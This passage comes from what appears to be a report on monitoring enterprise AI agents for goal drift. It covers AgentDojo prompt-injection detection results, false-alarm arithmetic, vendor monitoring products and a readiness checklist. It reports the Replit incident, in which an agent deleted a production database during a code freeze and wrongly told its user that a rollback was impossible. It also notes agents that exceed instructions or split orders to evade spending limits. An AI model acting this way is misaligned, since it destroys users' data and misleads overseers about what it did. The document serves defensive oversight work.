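| The request and its context | 43% | 2% | 70% | 41% | 60% |
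| The same, plus the original policies and configuration | 45% | 8% | 57% | 50% | 64% |
| The request and its context, plus the Intent Profile | 79% | 76% | 86% | 72% | 82% |

The gain from 45% to 79% is surprisingly large, because the profile was drawn from policies and configuration the classifier already had. Without the profile, the classifier made little use of that information and often labelled harmless-looking requests benign even when they fell outside the agent's job. This suggests that a company should state an agent's limits explicitly instead of giving a monitor a folder of policies.

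The gain may be smaller on real requests, because the policies were short summaries written for the experiment, while a real company's policies fill many documents and leave more out. MAI-Thinking-1 also both wrote the profiles and helped decide which examples to keep, so its interpretation of each agent's limits could have affected both steps. To avoid a similar overlap, Copty and colleagues used DeepSeek as the classifier and a different model to write the requests.

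They also tried using the profile to prevent drift. In a simulation, an unprotected agent responded correctly 69% of the time, averaged over the four classes. Adding the profile's limits to its system prompt raised this to 83%, compared with 80% and 81% for two other ways of strengthening a prompt. Using the profile to rewrite or block inputs before they reached the agent raised it to 85%. Both uses of the profile made the agent less helpful. It fulfilled 97% of benign requests without protection, 94% with the profile's limits in its prompt and 91% when inputs were rewritten or blocked.

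### Detecting successful attacks in AgentDojo

The second experiment is closer to drift detection because it judged completed runs. Copty and colleagues ran four AgentDojo agents, which handled office work, travel, banking and Slack messages, all using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The 10,536 usable runs comprised 2,480 successful attacks, 7,959 failed attacks and 97 ordinary runs with no attack. AgentDojo's software determined whether each attack had succeeded by checking the agent's actions and the changes in the simulated accounts, so the labels didn't depend on a language model's output.

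The monitors had to flag successful attacks and pass everything else. Each gave every run a score from 0 to 1, and a company using such a monitor has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more acceptable runs. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of successful attacks caught against the share of acceptable runs flagged at every possible threshold. AUROC is the area under that curve, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect detector. Wang used the same measure to test Nautilus Compass.

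In the table below, precision is the share of alarms that were correct and recall is the share of successful attacks caught, both at a threshold of 0.5. The last column is calculated from the other figures and does not appear in the paper.

| Monitor | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace only | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% | 11.5% |
| Trace and original configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% | 13.0% |
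| Trace and Intent Profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% | 9.1% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% | 1.2% |

The profile-based monitor had the best AUROC, but AlignmentCheck was much better at the fixed threshold, where it caught almost as many attacks with far fewer false alarms. The rankings can differ because AUROC measures performance across all thresholds, while a company uses only one at a time.

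AlignmentCheck's lower AUROC is mostly due to the attacks it missed. Its published figures imply that, on average, those attacks scored below over 90% of the acceptable runs it passed. Lowering its threshold would therefore add many false alarms before it caught many more attacks. The profile-based monitor probably needs a threshold above 0.5, since Copty and colleagues report that its ROC curve is particularly strong at low false-positive rates. But they give precision and recall only at 0.5, so a company would have to find a suitable threshold from its own runs.

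Every user request in AgentDojo is assumed to be legitimate, which suits AlignmentCheck because it judges the agent's actions against the user's request. All the attacks came from text planted in material the agent read. The experiment therefore did not cover an employee who asks for gift cards, the case where the profile should help most, or an agent that drifts without an attacker.

For the comparison, Copty and colleagues also changed Meta's AlignmentCheck to return a score instead of true or false, and gave it the tool results that Meta leaves out. They had no commercial stake in AlignmentCheck, but they were proposing a rival, so the experiment was not an independent test. Nobody outside the project has published a test of the profile-based monitor.

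### False alarms when drift is rare

The false-positive rates in the last column follow from the number of runs. The profile-based monitor caught 93.3% of 2,480 attacks, or about 2,314. If those made up 75.9% of its alarms, it also raised about 735 false alarms, or 9.1% of the 8,056 acceptable runs. The same calculation for AlignmentCheck gives about 97 false alarms, or 1.2%.

Those rates look tolerable when almost a quarter of the runs are successful attacks, but much worse when drift is rare. Suppose the purchasing agent completes 10,000 runs and drifts in 10 of them. At the rates above, each monitor would catch about 9 of the 10, but the profile-based monitor would also raise about 900 false alarms, and AlignmentCheck about 120. If each alarm took five minutes to review, a person would spend roughly 76 hours on the profile-based monitor's alarms and 11 on AlignmentCheck's.

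The share of alarms that are correct falls quickly as drift gets rarer:

| Share of runs that drift | Correct alarms, profile-based monitor | Correct alarms, AlignmentCheck |
|---|---|---|
| 23.5%, as in the experiment | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 43% |
| 0.1%, as in the example | 1% | 7% |

This calculation assumes that the monitors would make mistakes at the same rate on ordinary work, which there is little reason to expect. Nearly 99% of the acceptable runs in the experiment were failed attacks, which may be easier or harder to judge than an ordinary task such as ordering toner. AlignmentCheck raised about as many false alarms as there were ordinary runs, so the published totals are consistent with it flagging all 97 ordinary runs or none of them.

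In Meta's earlier test, AlignmentCheck flagged one in ten of AgentDojo's correctly completed tasks. If it flagged the purchasing agent's ordinary runs at the same rate, 10,000 runs would produce nearly 1,000 false alarms. That test used a different monitoring model and checked each action separately, so it doesn't contradict the 1.2% figure, but it shows how much the false-alarm rate can depend on the set-up.

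Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that uses a model to decide whether an action can go ahead without the user's approval. The mistakes that worry Anthropic include one in which a model misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports Anthropic's own results. The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. At the reported rates, 10,000 requests with 10 bad actions would yield about 8 correct alarms and 40 false ones. This is much more manageable, though a coding agent's actions may be easier or harder to judge than purchases.

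A company can measure a monitor's false-positive rate on its own work by running the monitor on orders that a person has already accepted. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 accepted orders without an alarm.

It can also run the monitor less often. Chennabasappa and colleagues are exploring checks that run only when the stakes are high. For the purchasing agent, ordinary code could pass every order whose products are on a list of common supplies and send only the rest to the monitor. If 500 of the 10,000 runs went to the monitor, a 9.1% false-positive rate would produce about 45 false alarms instead of 900. The real number could be higher because unfamiliar orders are probably harder to judge, and the monitor would miss any drift in how the agent chose or researched common supplies.

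To cut the cost of each check, Copty and colleagues suggest having a large model write the profile once and a smaller, faster model compare runs with it. They have not yet measured how much this would reduce accuracy.

### Checks that companies can use

Microsoft sells two checks called Task Adherence, which judge an agent against different references. The first examines a tool call before it runs. *Keeping Agents on Track* (katelynrothney, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, announced this check in October 2025 as a defence against "task drift". The developer's software sends Microsoft the conversation, the list of tools and the planned call. Microsoft returns true or false, with a reason when it detects a problem, and the developer decides whether to block the call, log it or ask a person.

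In an example from Microsoft's *Task adherence*, an employee asks how much annual leave she has left. If the agent plans to submit a leave application, the check should flag it. The purchasing agent would make a similar mistake if an employee asked what toner costs and it ordered a cartridge. The agent's profile doesn't forbid ordering toner, so comparing the order with the user's request is better suited to catching this mistake than comparing it with the profile.

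The announcement describes a check against both the user's request and the developer's system instructions, but the documentation lists only user, assistant and tool roles for messages, with none for a system prompt. A company that wants to enforce a rule against gift cards should test whether the check covers that rule. The documentation dates from April 2026 and uses a preview version of the interface. Input is limited to 100,000 characters, which a long run could exceed, and Microsoft may process the data in another US or EU region.

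The second check is an evaluator in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, that judges a finished run against the agent's system message and returns pass or fail, according to Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*. This is closer to the Intent Profile, but the system message covers only the developer's part of it. A company policy that nobody copied into the prompt would not affect the result. Companies can also omit the system message from the data they submit, which removes the evaluator's main reference. Microsoft runs this evaluator by default when developers use Foundry evaluations in its Agent Framework, but it advises against using the preview in production. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Agent evaluators (preview) (classic)* still described agent evaluation as a public preview.

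Amazon's product is further along. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that companies could use the service to sample and score live traces. AWS's *Evaluate agent performance with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations* explains that the service converts traces from different agent frameworks into one format and has a language model score them. Sampling traces can miss rare drift.

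One of Amazon's 13 built-in evaluators measures the goal success rate, which AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator* defines as whether a conversation meets the user's goals. An agent can meet those goals while acting outside its stated purpose. For example, it might get an employee the gift cards she asked for, or search somebody's mailbox before getting an employee the right toner.

Strands Agents is an agent framework that works with Amazon's service. Its *Goal success rate evaluator* can either infer the user's goals or use explicit criteria, to which a company could add "the agent bought no gift cards". Amazon also supports custom evaluators, so a company could write one around an Intent Profile, but it would have to test that evaluator itself.

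Claude Code's auto mode is probably the most widely used check of this kind that runs before an agent acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure, including in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. These are Anthropic's own results, and "manual review" means ordinary users approving prompts, which they may do without much thought. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI has monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts.

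| Check | Main reference | When it runs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck | The user's request | At each action | Open source, labelled experimental |
| Profile-based monitor | The agent's deployed purpose | Before or after a run | Research prototype |
| Microsoft's Task Adherence check | The user's request | Before a tool call | Preview |
| Microsoft's Task Adherence evaluator | The agent's system message | After a run | Preview |
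| Amazon's goal success evaluator | The user's goals | On sampled live traces, or on demand | Generally available |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The user's intent | Before an action | On by default in several plans |

Microsoft's documentation for its two checks includes no detection rate or false-positive rate, so a buyer can't estimate how many alarms to expect. An outsider can't easily check the verdicts either. A seller who disputed a gift-card order could ask for the trace and the profile and run a monitor on them, but both would come from the company, and a different model might reach a different verdict.

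## What the tools cover together and what is missing

The seven classes of tool cover different parts of the purchasing agent, and most compare the agent with something other than its declared objective. The table uses the same maturity scale for the end of 2025 and November 2026.

| Class of tool | What it proves or measures | Reference | Who can check the result | End of 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
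| Registries and identities | Which agent acted and who is responsible for it | The company's records | The company, and outsiders for some signatures | Preview (Agent 365) | Generally available, with parts in preview |
| Signed mandates | That a user authorised purchases within set limits | The limits the user signed | Sellers and card companies | Preview (AP2) | Preview |
| Hardware attestation | Which program and files a machine loaded | Approved hashes | Anyone with the approved hashes and the signer's public key | Hardware generally available, evidence about agents a research prototype | The same |
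| Checks on hosted models | Whether the answers fit the claimed model | A trusted copy of the model, or its past answers | Any customer, within limits for closed models | Research prototype | Research prototype |
| Goal-drift experiments | How far a model departs from its task in simulated work | The assigned goal or a list of violations | Researchers who can rerun the scenarios | Research prototype | Research prototype |
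| Statistical tests on traces | Whether the agent's mix of actions has changed | A baseline | The company | Generally available | Generally available |
| Monitors that judge actions | Whether an action fits a goal | The user's request or the agent's purpose | The company | Preview or experimental | Generally available for the user's request, preview or prototype for the agent's purpose |

### What changed during 2026

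Only the registries and the monitors clearly moved up in maturity. Microsoft put Agent 365 on general sale in May, Amazon released its evaluation service for production in March, and Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Each company could finish its product largely alone because it already controlled the accounts, traces or agents involved. Mandates work only if sellers and card companies adopt the same fields, and proving which model answered requires the model provider's help. That is probably why neither moved up, although the FIDO Alliance took over work on the mandate specifications in April.

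The monitors moved only part of the way, because the ones on sale mostly judge an agent against the user's request.

Independent tests remain scarce. One of the few, by Cai and colleagues, found that an older test for swapped models could miss partial substitutions.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

A real failure helps show how the tools would work together. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using the coding agent of Replit, which hosts software development. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", as SFist (2025) reported from his screenshots. The agent still deleted his production database.

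Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July and called it "unacceptable", according to LatestLY. The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) nevertheless refers to permanent data loss, and it describes the agent as fabricating data to cover up the error. Since the summary is wrong about the data loss, its claim about the agent's motive needs better evidence.

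The agent's explanation doesn't supply it. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as writing that it "panicked instead of thinking", but a model can produce such a sentence regardless of what caused the command.

The next table is an untested analysis based on these public accounts. It assumes that Lemkin or Replit had each class of tool in place.

| Class of tool | Before the deletion | During it | Afterwards |
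|---|---|---|---|
| Registries and identities | The agent's access to the production database | Little, because the agent used access it already had | Which account sent the command |
| Signed mandates | A signed ban on changes to production data | A refusal, if the database checked the mandate | What Lemkin had authorised |
| Hardware attestation | Whether the machine loaded the approved software and prompt | Whether a named guardrail checked the command | Signed evidence of both |
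| Checks on hosted models | Whether the model had changed since its last test | Nothing | Whether a changed model was a possible cause |
| Goal-drift experiments | How readily the model overstepped in similar tasks | Nothing | A scenario for retesting the agent |
| Statistical tests on traces | Any earlier rise in risky commands | Probably nothing in time, because one command did the damage | When the agent's behaviour changed, if it did |
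| Monitors that judge actions | Earlier breaches of the instructions | A chance to block the command | A verdict that the deletion broke the freeze |

A monitor had the best chance of detecting the problem. Deleting a database during a freeze violates a clear instruction, so the monitor would have needed neither a baseline nor a difficult judgement about purpose. But it would have had to run before the command, with the freeze instruction in its input. It could also have made a mistake, as Claude Code's auto mode sometimes did in Anthropic's own test.

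Restricting the agent's access is more reliable. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving rollback, and building a "planning-only" mode in which the agent can't touch live code. If the agent has no access to production data, it can't delete that data, however it interprets the word "freeze". IMDA gives the same advice about hard limits. Restricting access needs no attestation or drift detection.

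The tools would have been more useful in the investigation. A full trace would show whether the freeze instruction was still in the model's context when it sent the command, or whether the software had dropped it while shortening the conversation. It would also show whether the agent tried a rollback before declaring one impossible. But the trace needs to be stored where a rollback won't change it. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback that covers the AI's conversation context as well as the database, so restoring the data could remove part of the evidence.

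### What developers disclose about their agents

A buyer who wants to avoid Lemkin's experience could start with what a developer publishes about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and there was no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. The missing share was highest for enterprise products, at 66%, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat applications.

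Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This matters for drift because a test of the model alone leaves out the agent's tools, memory and instructions, which also affect its behaviour.

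Monitoring was also uneven. Ten agents gave users detailed traces of their actions, and six showed summarised reasoning without the tool calls. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many of the enterprise products, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether customers could monitor individual runs.

The Index records only what developers disclose publicly, and they may share other results with customers under confidentiality agreements. Its researchers ran no tests of their own. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. The cut-off also came before Agent 365 and Amazon's evaluation service went on general sale, so some of the monitoring figures are probably out of date.

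### Evidence of the pursued objective

The procurement manager can sign the purchasing agent's declared objective, and a monitor can score its actions, but neither establishes what the agent is working towards. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* argues that most companies control the systems around their agents, and that an agent's reasoning can turn a series of compliant actions into a non-compliant outcome. This happens when the purchasing agent splits an order to stay under its $500 limit.

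CrowdStrike, which sells security software, promises to fill the gap. When it agreed to buy the monitoring company Fiddler in November, it said that customers would be able to see what every agent did and "prove it stayed within its task" (CrowdStrike, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *CrowdStrike To Reportedly Buy AI Security Startups For $495M* reports that the resulting product, Falcon Observe, should be generally available in CrowdStrike's current fiscal quarter, which ends in January 2027. Such a product could supply useful evidence about recorded actions, but it couldn't distinguish between objectives that lead to the same purchases.

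Tests designed to distinguish between rival objectives, such as running the agent through a month with full cupboards, would give better evidence. If the company ran these tests in a measured environment, as attestable audits do for safety benchmarks, it could tie the results to the exact agent it later deploys. The model provider would have to take part, because the company can't measure a rented model. Even then, the tests would rule out only the rival objectives that somebody had thought of, so some of this gap would remain.

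### A format for objectives outside payments

A card company can read the purchasing agent's $500 limit because AP2 has a field for it. Outside payments, four tools each cover part of an objective: Bernstein's mandate for tool calls, Zhou's tool certificate, Messous's list of claims and the Intent Profile. Their structures differ, so a monitor that reads an Intent Profile would need Bernstein's mandate translated, and a mistake in translation would change the rule.

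*Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a review of 23 governance products by the research firm Frontier, argues that a credit-risk model, a customer-service assistant and a purchasing agent may need different assurance but should be able to use compatible definitions of owner, approval and exception. The FIDO Alliance, whose second working group deals with how users delegate actions to agents, is the most likely source of a wider standard.

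A common format would have to mark which rules ordinary code can check and which require judgement. Otherwise, a seller whose software enforces only the price may assume someone else has enforced "office supplies only". The file would also need an expiry date and an order of precedence like the Intent Profile's.

### A link between the signed purpose and the monitor

Suppose the manager signs a profile that prohibits gift cards, and an engineer later deletes that line from the copy the monitor reads. The manager's signature is still valid on her own copy, but the monitor now passes gift-card orders. An auditor who sees a valid signature and a clean report has no reason to check whether both refer to the same version of the profile.

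The monitor could prevent this by signing a record of what it compared:

*record* = Sign(Hash(*profile*), Hash(*trace*), *verdict*)

The auditor would hash the profile that the manager signed and check that the result matches the first part of the record. To show that a monitor produced the verdict, the company could run the monitor in an enclave, as Proof-of-Guardrail does with a guardrail. That design already measures the guardrail's settings, so editing a profile stored among them would change the measurement. The judging model would also have to run inside the enclave. This combination is an inference from existing designs, and it would not prove that the trace was complete.

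OneTrust, which sells compliance software, advertises monitoring aligned with an AI system's "intended purpose and approved use". This addresses the same problem inside one company's product. A buyer should ask which version of the purpose each alert refers to, and whether an outside auditor can confirm it.

### A test of slow drift on ordinary work

Developers of drift detectors mostly choose their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. AgentDojo comes closest to a shared benchmark. But AgentDojo's planted attacks, the stress test from Cao and colleagues, and Fernandez's scripted runs cannot show how soon a detector would notice an agent that escalates slightly fewer requests each month during routine work.

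The testing products that larger companies bought in 2026 don't obviously fill this gap. OpenAI (2026) describes Promptfoo as a platform for finding and fixing vulnerabilities during development. Dreadnode, which CrowdStrike has agreed to buy, tries more than 100 known attack strategies on a customer's agents, according to Asianet Newsable. These tests are valuable, but an agent can pass all of them and later drift from its assigned objective.

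A shared test would need a long record of accepted work, including new seasons and catalogues, with gradual changes introduced on known dates. Developers could then report how long after a change their tool raises an alarm and how many false alarms it raises a month, so that buyers can compare tools. The main obstacle is probably the cost of reviewers' time. If an agent completes 1,000 runs a month and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, labelling a year of runs takes 1,000 hours. Companies also have good reasons not to publish their traces, which contain prices, names and private messages.

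### Coverage across vendors

The purchasing agent might run on Amazon's cloud, use OpenAI's model and appear in Microsoft's registry, but none of the three companies would see all of it. Staufer and colleagues describe the same problem in HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, where HubSpot can't foresee every use of an agent and the customer can't inspect the model. Agents from outside suppliers are even harder to check because, as Forrester points out, the customer doesn't control their code, prompts or tests.

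Outsiders have trouble even recognising an agent. Seven of the 30 agents in the Index published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests, which let sites verify the sender with a public key.

Frontier advises buyers to treat reach and enforcement separately, since a product can list every agent in a company but stop only some of them. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian, on general sale since September, is one attempt to combine the two. CrowdStrike (2026) says the product enforces policy inside Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot, OpenCode and Cursor. The company also says controls inside an agent miss the model's response and can't catch every action, so Guardian adds checks on the network and on the employee's computer. Asianet Newsable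 mentions a new connection to Amazon's guardrails that targets prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. Neither category covers a purchasing agent on Amazon's cloud that orders gift cards because an employee asked for them.

### Who owns the monitors

Wider coverage would be worth more if the companies selling it had no stake in the agents they watch. Several specialist firms changed hands in 2026:

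| Firm | Buyer | Announced or reported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langfuse | ClickHouse, a database company | 16 January | Completed |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 9 March | Agreed |
| Galileo | Cisco, for its Splunk monitoring business | 9 April | Completed |
| Arize, which makes Phoenix | Dynatrace, a monitoring company | 13 August | Completed |
| Haize Labs | Beacon | 18 September | Reported as bought |
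| Fiddler | CrowdStrike | 3 November | Agreed |

The companies have confirmed all of these except the Haize Labs sale. ClickHouse (2026) announced that it had already completed its purchase, and Splunk has renamed Galileo's product Splunk Agent Observability. Dynatrace (2026) valued its deal at $915 million, and *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* (Daws, 2026) reported its completion on 2 October.

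Most of these buyers don't supply the models behind the agents. The Index found that nearly all of its 30 agents relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. So ClickHouse, Cisco, Dynatrace and CrowdStrike have less reason than those three to play down a model's failures. They want to sell more of their own software, which may tie a customer to one supplier but shouldn't bias the results much.

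OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo into the platform on which customers create and run agents, so the same company would supply the model, the platform and the test. Microsoft and Amazon are in a similar position with their own evaluators. Haize Labs may also have lost some independence. Dina (2026) reports in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* that Beacon will apply its testing and monitoring to 45 software companies to stop Beacon's own agents from going wrong.

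Combining these roles has some advantages. A provider can see parts of a model that outsiders can't, and it can fix faults as soon as it finds them. It also has a commercial incentive to prevent failures, because it loses customers if its agents delete their databases. But the provider chooses which results to publish, and the record of disclosure in the Index is a reason not to rely only on what it publishes.

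Open-source tools give buyers some protection, because a company can run its own copy if a new owner changes direction. Langfuse (2026) says it remains committed to open source and self-hosting, and promises "no immediate changes". Dynatrace says Arize will continue to support Phoenix while its functions move into Dynatrace's product over time. These are statements of intent, so a company that depends on either tool should keep its traces in a portable format.

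An independently owned monitor may also lack independent evidence. CrowdStrike can place its sensor inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, because Anthropic cooperates. On other platforms, a monitor may receive only the trace that the platform exports. If that trace leaves out the contents of the purchasing agent's orders, an independent monitor will miss the gift cards, just as the platform's own monitor would.

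## How an enterprise can assess its readiness

Surveys suggest that many companies don't know which agents they run. A readiness assessment should therefore start by identifying those agents, well before the company considers a drift monitor. It also has to test whether each control works, because a company can own most of these tools and still fail to detect drift.

### What executives report about their companies

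According to IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in motion* (2026), 18% of organisations keep a complete inventory of their AI and 27% know where their AI is in use. The institute and the Dubai Future Foundation surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 20 countries in late 2025 and early 2026. The figures cover all AI, so the share with a complete inventory of agents could be higher or lower. The report describes the inventory as "complete" in one place and "current" in another, but an inventory that was complete when it was made can go out of date within months.

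IBM sells governance software and consulting, and its report recommends a platform that coordinates all of a company's AI. It claims that organisations with this approach are 13 times more likely to be scaling AI. That figure comes from comparing the top and bottom quarters of an index that includes adoption of such platforms, so it shows only a correlation. A low inventory figure also suits IBM, but executives have little reason to make their own companies look disorganised.

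McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers agents more directly. McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 and scored them on four levels, from foundational practices to a comprehensive programme. About 30% reached level three or higher on governance and controls for agents. The respondents worked in or knew about AI governance, risk or investment, so many were in effect assessing their own work. McKinsey also advises companies on AI, so it has an interest in finding room for improvement. It scored agent governance for the first time this year, so there are no earlier scores for comparison.

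Organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged 2.6 in McKinsey's survey, and those without one averaged 1.8. The owner may not be the cause of the gap, because a company that takes the subject seriously will probably both name an owner and do the other work. Still, naming one takes little effort. The share of organisations that reported an AI incident stayed at about 8%, but companies can't report incidents they don't notice, such as the purchasing agent's six months of cake orders.

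The IBM Institute for Business Value surveyed 2,000 technology executives for *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026). They expected their companies to run an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than at the time of the survey. Seventy percent said that teams deployed technology faster than IT could track it, and only 11% felt completely prepared for the agents they expected within a year. If a full assessment took two days per agent, assessing 1,661 agents would take one person about 15 years, so a company has to choose which agents to assess fully.

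### What the frameworks and laws require

IMDA gives the most detailed public guidance on agents. It advises companies to issue and track all agent identities from one central system, and to record whether an agent acted on its own or for a particular user. It also says that nobody should be able to delete the records of an agent's failures, and that each type of alert should have a planned response, from a scheduled review to halting the agent until a person has looked at it. Its guidance on defining an agent's purpose is less detailed. IMDA expects leaders to define permitted uses and teams to test whether agents follow policy, but it provides no format for recording an agent's purpose.

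ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in 2023. It covers documenting intended use, monitoring and keeping event logs. An outside body can certify that a company meets the standard. The certificate applies to the company's management system and does not show that any one agent behaves well.

The US standards agency NIST has a project on identity and authorisation for agents, which took public comments until 2 April 2026. The law firm Pillsbury notes that such NIST work is not binding but often influences regulators' expectations and purchasing standards. The project may lead to a demonstration of how existing identity standards apply to agents, so it is too early to use it as a standard for assessing drift.

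In an opinion piece for ISACA, Balasubramanian proposes an "intent check", a short review that a team holds before automating a control. The team asks why the control exists, whether that reason still applies, and what changes when software runs it at scale. Suppose the company set its $500 limit so that a manager would see every large purchase. That reason still applies, but an agent can split a $520 order every day, whereas an employee would have to do it deliberately and might worry about getting caught. The check is useful here, but it examines controls rather than the agent's own purpose, and it is one author's proposal, not an ISACA standard.

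*The Agent Integrity Framework* (2026), a guide from the security vendor Proofpoint, sets out a five-level maturity model. At level 1, a company relies on general security tools. At level 2, it discovers its agents. At level 3, it defines what each agent may do in a manifest, a machine-readable list of the tools, data sources and models the agent may use and the limits on its behaviour. It detects anomalies at level 4 and blocks violations at level 5. Putting the manifest before detection is sensible, but the guide promotes a product that supplies much of levels 4 and 5. The levels also describe which features a company has switched on, and none requires a minimum detection rate.

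The EU AI Act adds legal duties for high-risk systems. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and assessing people's credit, but not buying office supplies. High-risk systems must record events automatically. A company that uses one must monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The provider must also monitor the system's performance after sale. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

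| Yardstick | Purpose | Logs | Monitoring | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Permitted uses and limits, in no set format | Agents' actions, with failures preserved | Alert thresholds with planned responses | Government guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Documented intended use | Event logs, at least while the system is in use | Of the system's operation | Certifiable standard |
| ISACA intent check | The reason for each control | Not covered | A single review before automation | One author's proposal |
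| Proofpoint | A manifest, at level 3 | Logs with security notes, at level 3 | Detection at level 4, blocking at level 5 | A vendor's model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider's stated purpose | Automatic, kept for at least six months | By the user company and the provider | Law, with duties postponed |

A company could follow any of these and still not know what share of drift its detector catches. IMDA comes closest to recommending such a test in its advice on the agent OpenClaw, where it tells companies to attempt forbidden actions before launch and confirm that the restrictions work.

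### Seven steps in order

An assessment can combine the useful parts of these yardsticks in seven steps:

| Step | Evidence an auditor could inspect | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A complete inventory with owners | The registry, compared with invoices, access keys and sign-in logs | Every other control, for any agent missing from the list |
| 2. A written purpose precise enough to test | The signed purpose, and the results when two people apply it separately to the same requests | Monitors that judge actions, because they have nothing definite to compare them with |
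| 3. Versioned configuration | Versions of the prompt, tools, model, permissions and memory rules, with an approver for each change | Test results, because nobody can tie them to the agent now in use |
| 4. Usable traces | One past run, reconstructed from request to result | Investigations, and tests that need the contents of an order |
| 5. An accepted baseline | The reviewed runs, with the reviewer's name and verdict on each | Statistical tests and estimates of false alarms |
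| 6. A detector tried on planted drift | The planted cases, with every hit, miss and false alarm | Trust in a quiet monitor, which may simply be broken |
| 7. A named person able to stop the agent | The record of a drill, with the time from the alarm to the agent's last action | The response to an alarm |

An auditor can better test the inventory by picking ten charges for model use from the company's invoices and looking in the registry for the agent behind each one. Picking ten agents from the registry and confirming that they exist would not reveal any that are missing from it.

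To test whether the agent's written purpose is clear, the procurement manager and an engineer could each use it to sort the same 20 requests into those the agent should fill and those it should refer to a person. They will agree about $520 of paper, but they may disagree about coffee or a desk lamp. If they do, a monitoring model that reads the same text is unlikely to judge those requests more reliably.

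IMDA describes a stricter arrangement at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that provides data-privacy technology. Before each monthly payroll, the human resources director signs a credential that lists the employee records the payroll agent may use, the contribution rates, the expense limits and the maximum total transfer. A hardware-based trusted execution environment blocks any action outside those terms. Payroll suits this arrangement because most of its rules are numbers or lists.

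Versioned configuration is useful only if important changes get a proper review. IMDA suggests that minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, may get a lighter review than a new model. That is risky when the prompt contains the spending limits. The company should decide how closely to review a change by what it affects, even if the change looks small. IMDA also recommends a review when the business around the agent changes, so an office move should trigger one even if nobody has edited the agent.

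The last step needs a drill because disabling an agent may not stop everything it has started. Its access tokens may work until they expire, and sellers will keep delivering its standing orders. The person in charge also needs a deputy, since the purchasing agent places orders overnight. IMDA advises companies to deny an action by default when its approvers are unreachable. Although this step comes last, because a full drill starts with an alarm, a company should have a working off switch before launch, even if the other six steps are incomplete.

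### Scoring the purchasing agent

Suppose the company has registered the purchasing agent in Agent 365, with the procurement manager as its sponsor. It keeps a hash of the prompt and a record of the tools, and it uses a dated version of the model. It has also bought a monitor that compares each month's tool calls with those of the first month. An auditor might score the agent as follows:

| Step | Result | Reason |
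|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Met | The registry names the manager, and the model provider's invoice leads to the same agent |
| Purpose | Partly met | The spending limits are clear, but nobody has defined office supplies |
| Configuration | Partly met | The prompt and tools have versions, but staff can add to the agent's memory without a record |
| Traces | Not met | The default settings leave out the items in each order |
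| Baseline | Not met | Nobody reviewed the first month, which includes a cake |
| Planted drift | Not met | Nobody has tried the monitor on a known case |
| Stopping the agent | Partly met | The manager can disable it, but she has no deputy and has never practised |

The agent fully meets only one of the seven steps, although the company has paid for a registry and a monitor. Identifying the first gap is more useful than calculating a total score, because the later steps build on the earlier ones. A better monitor would not help yet, because it would lack both a definition of office supplies and the contents of the orders.

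The company should therefore first agree on what counts as office supplies, then change its settings to record the items in each order. Next, someone should review past orders to build a new baseline, using the sellers' invoices for the months when the traces left the items out. To find the six cakes before any detector runs, the reviewer should group the orders by type of goods and read at least one from each group, since a small random sample could easily miss them.

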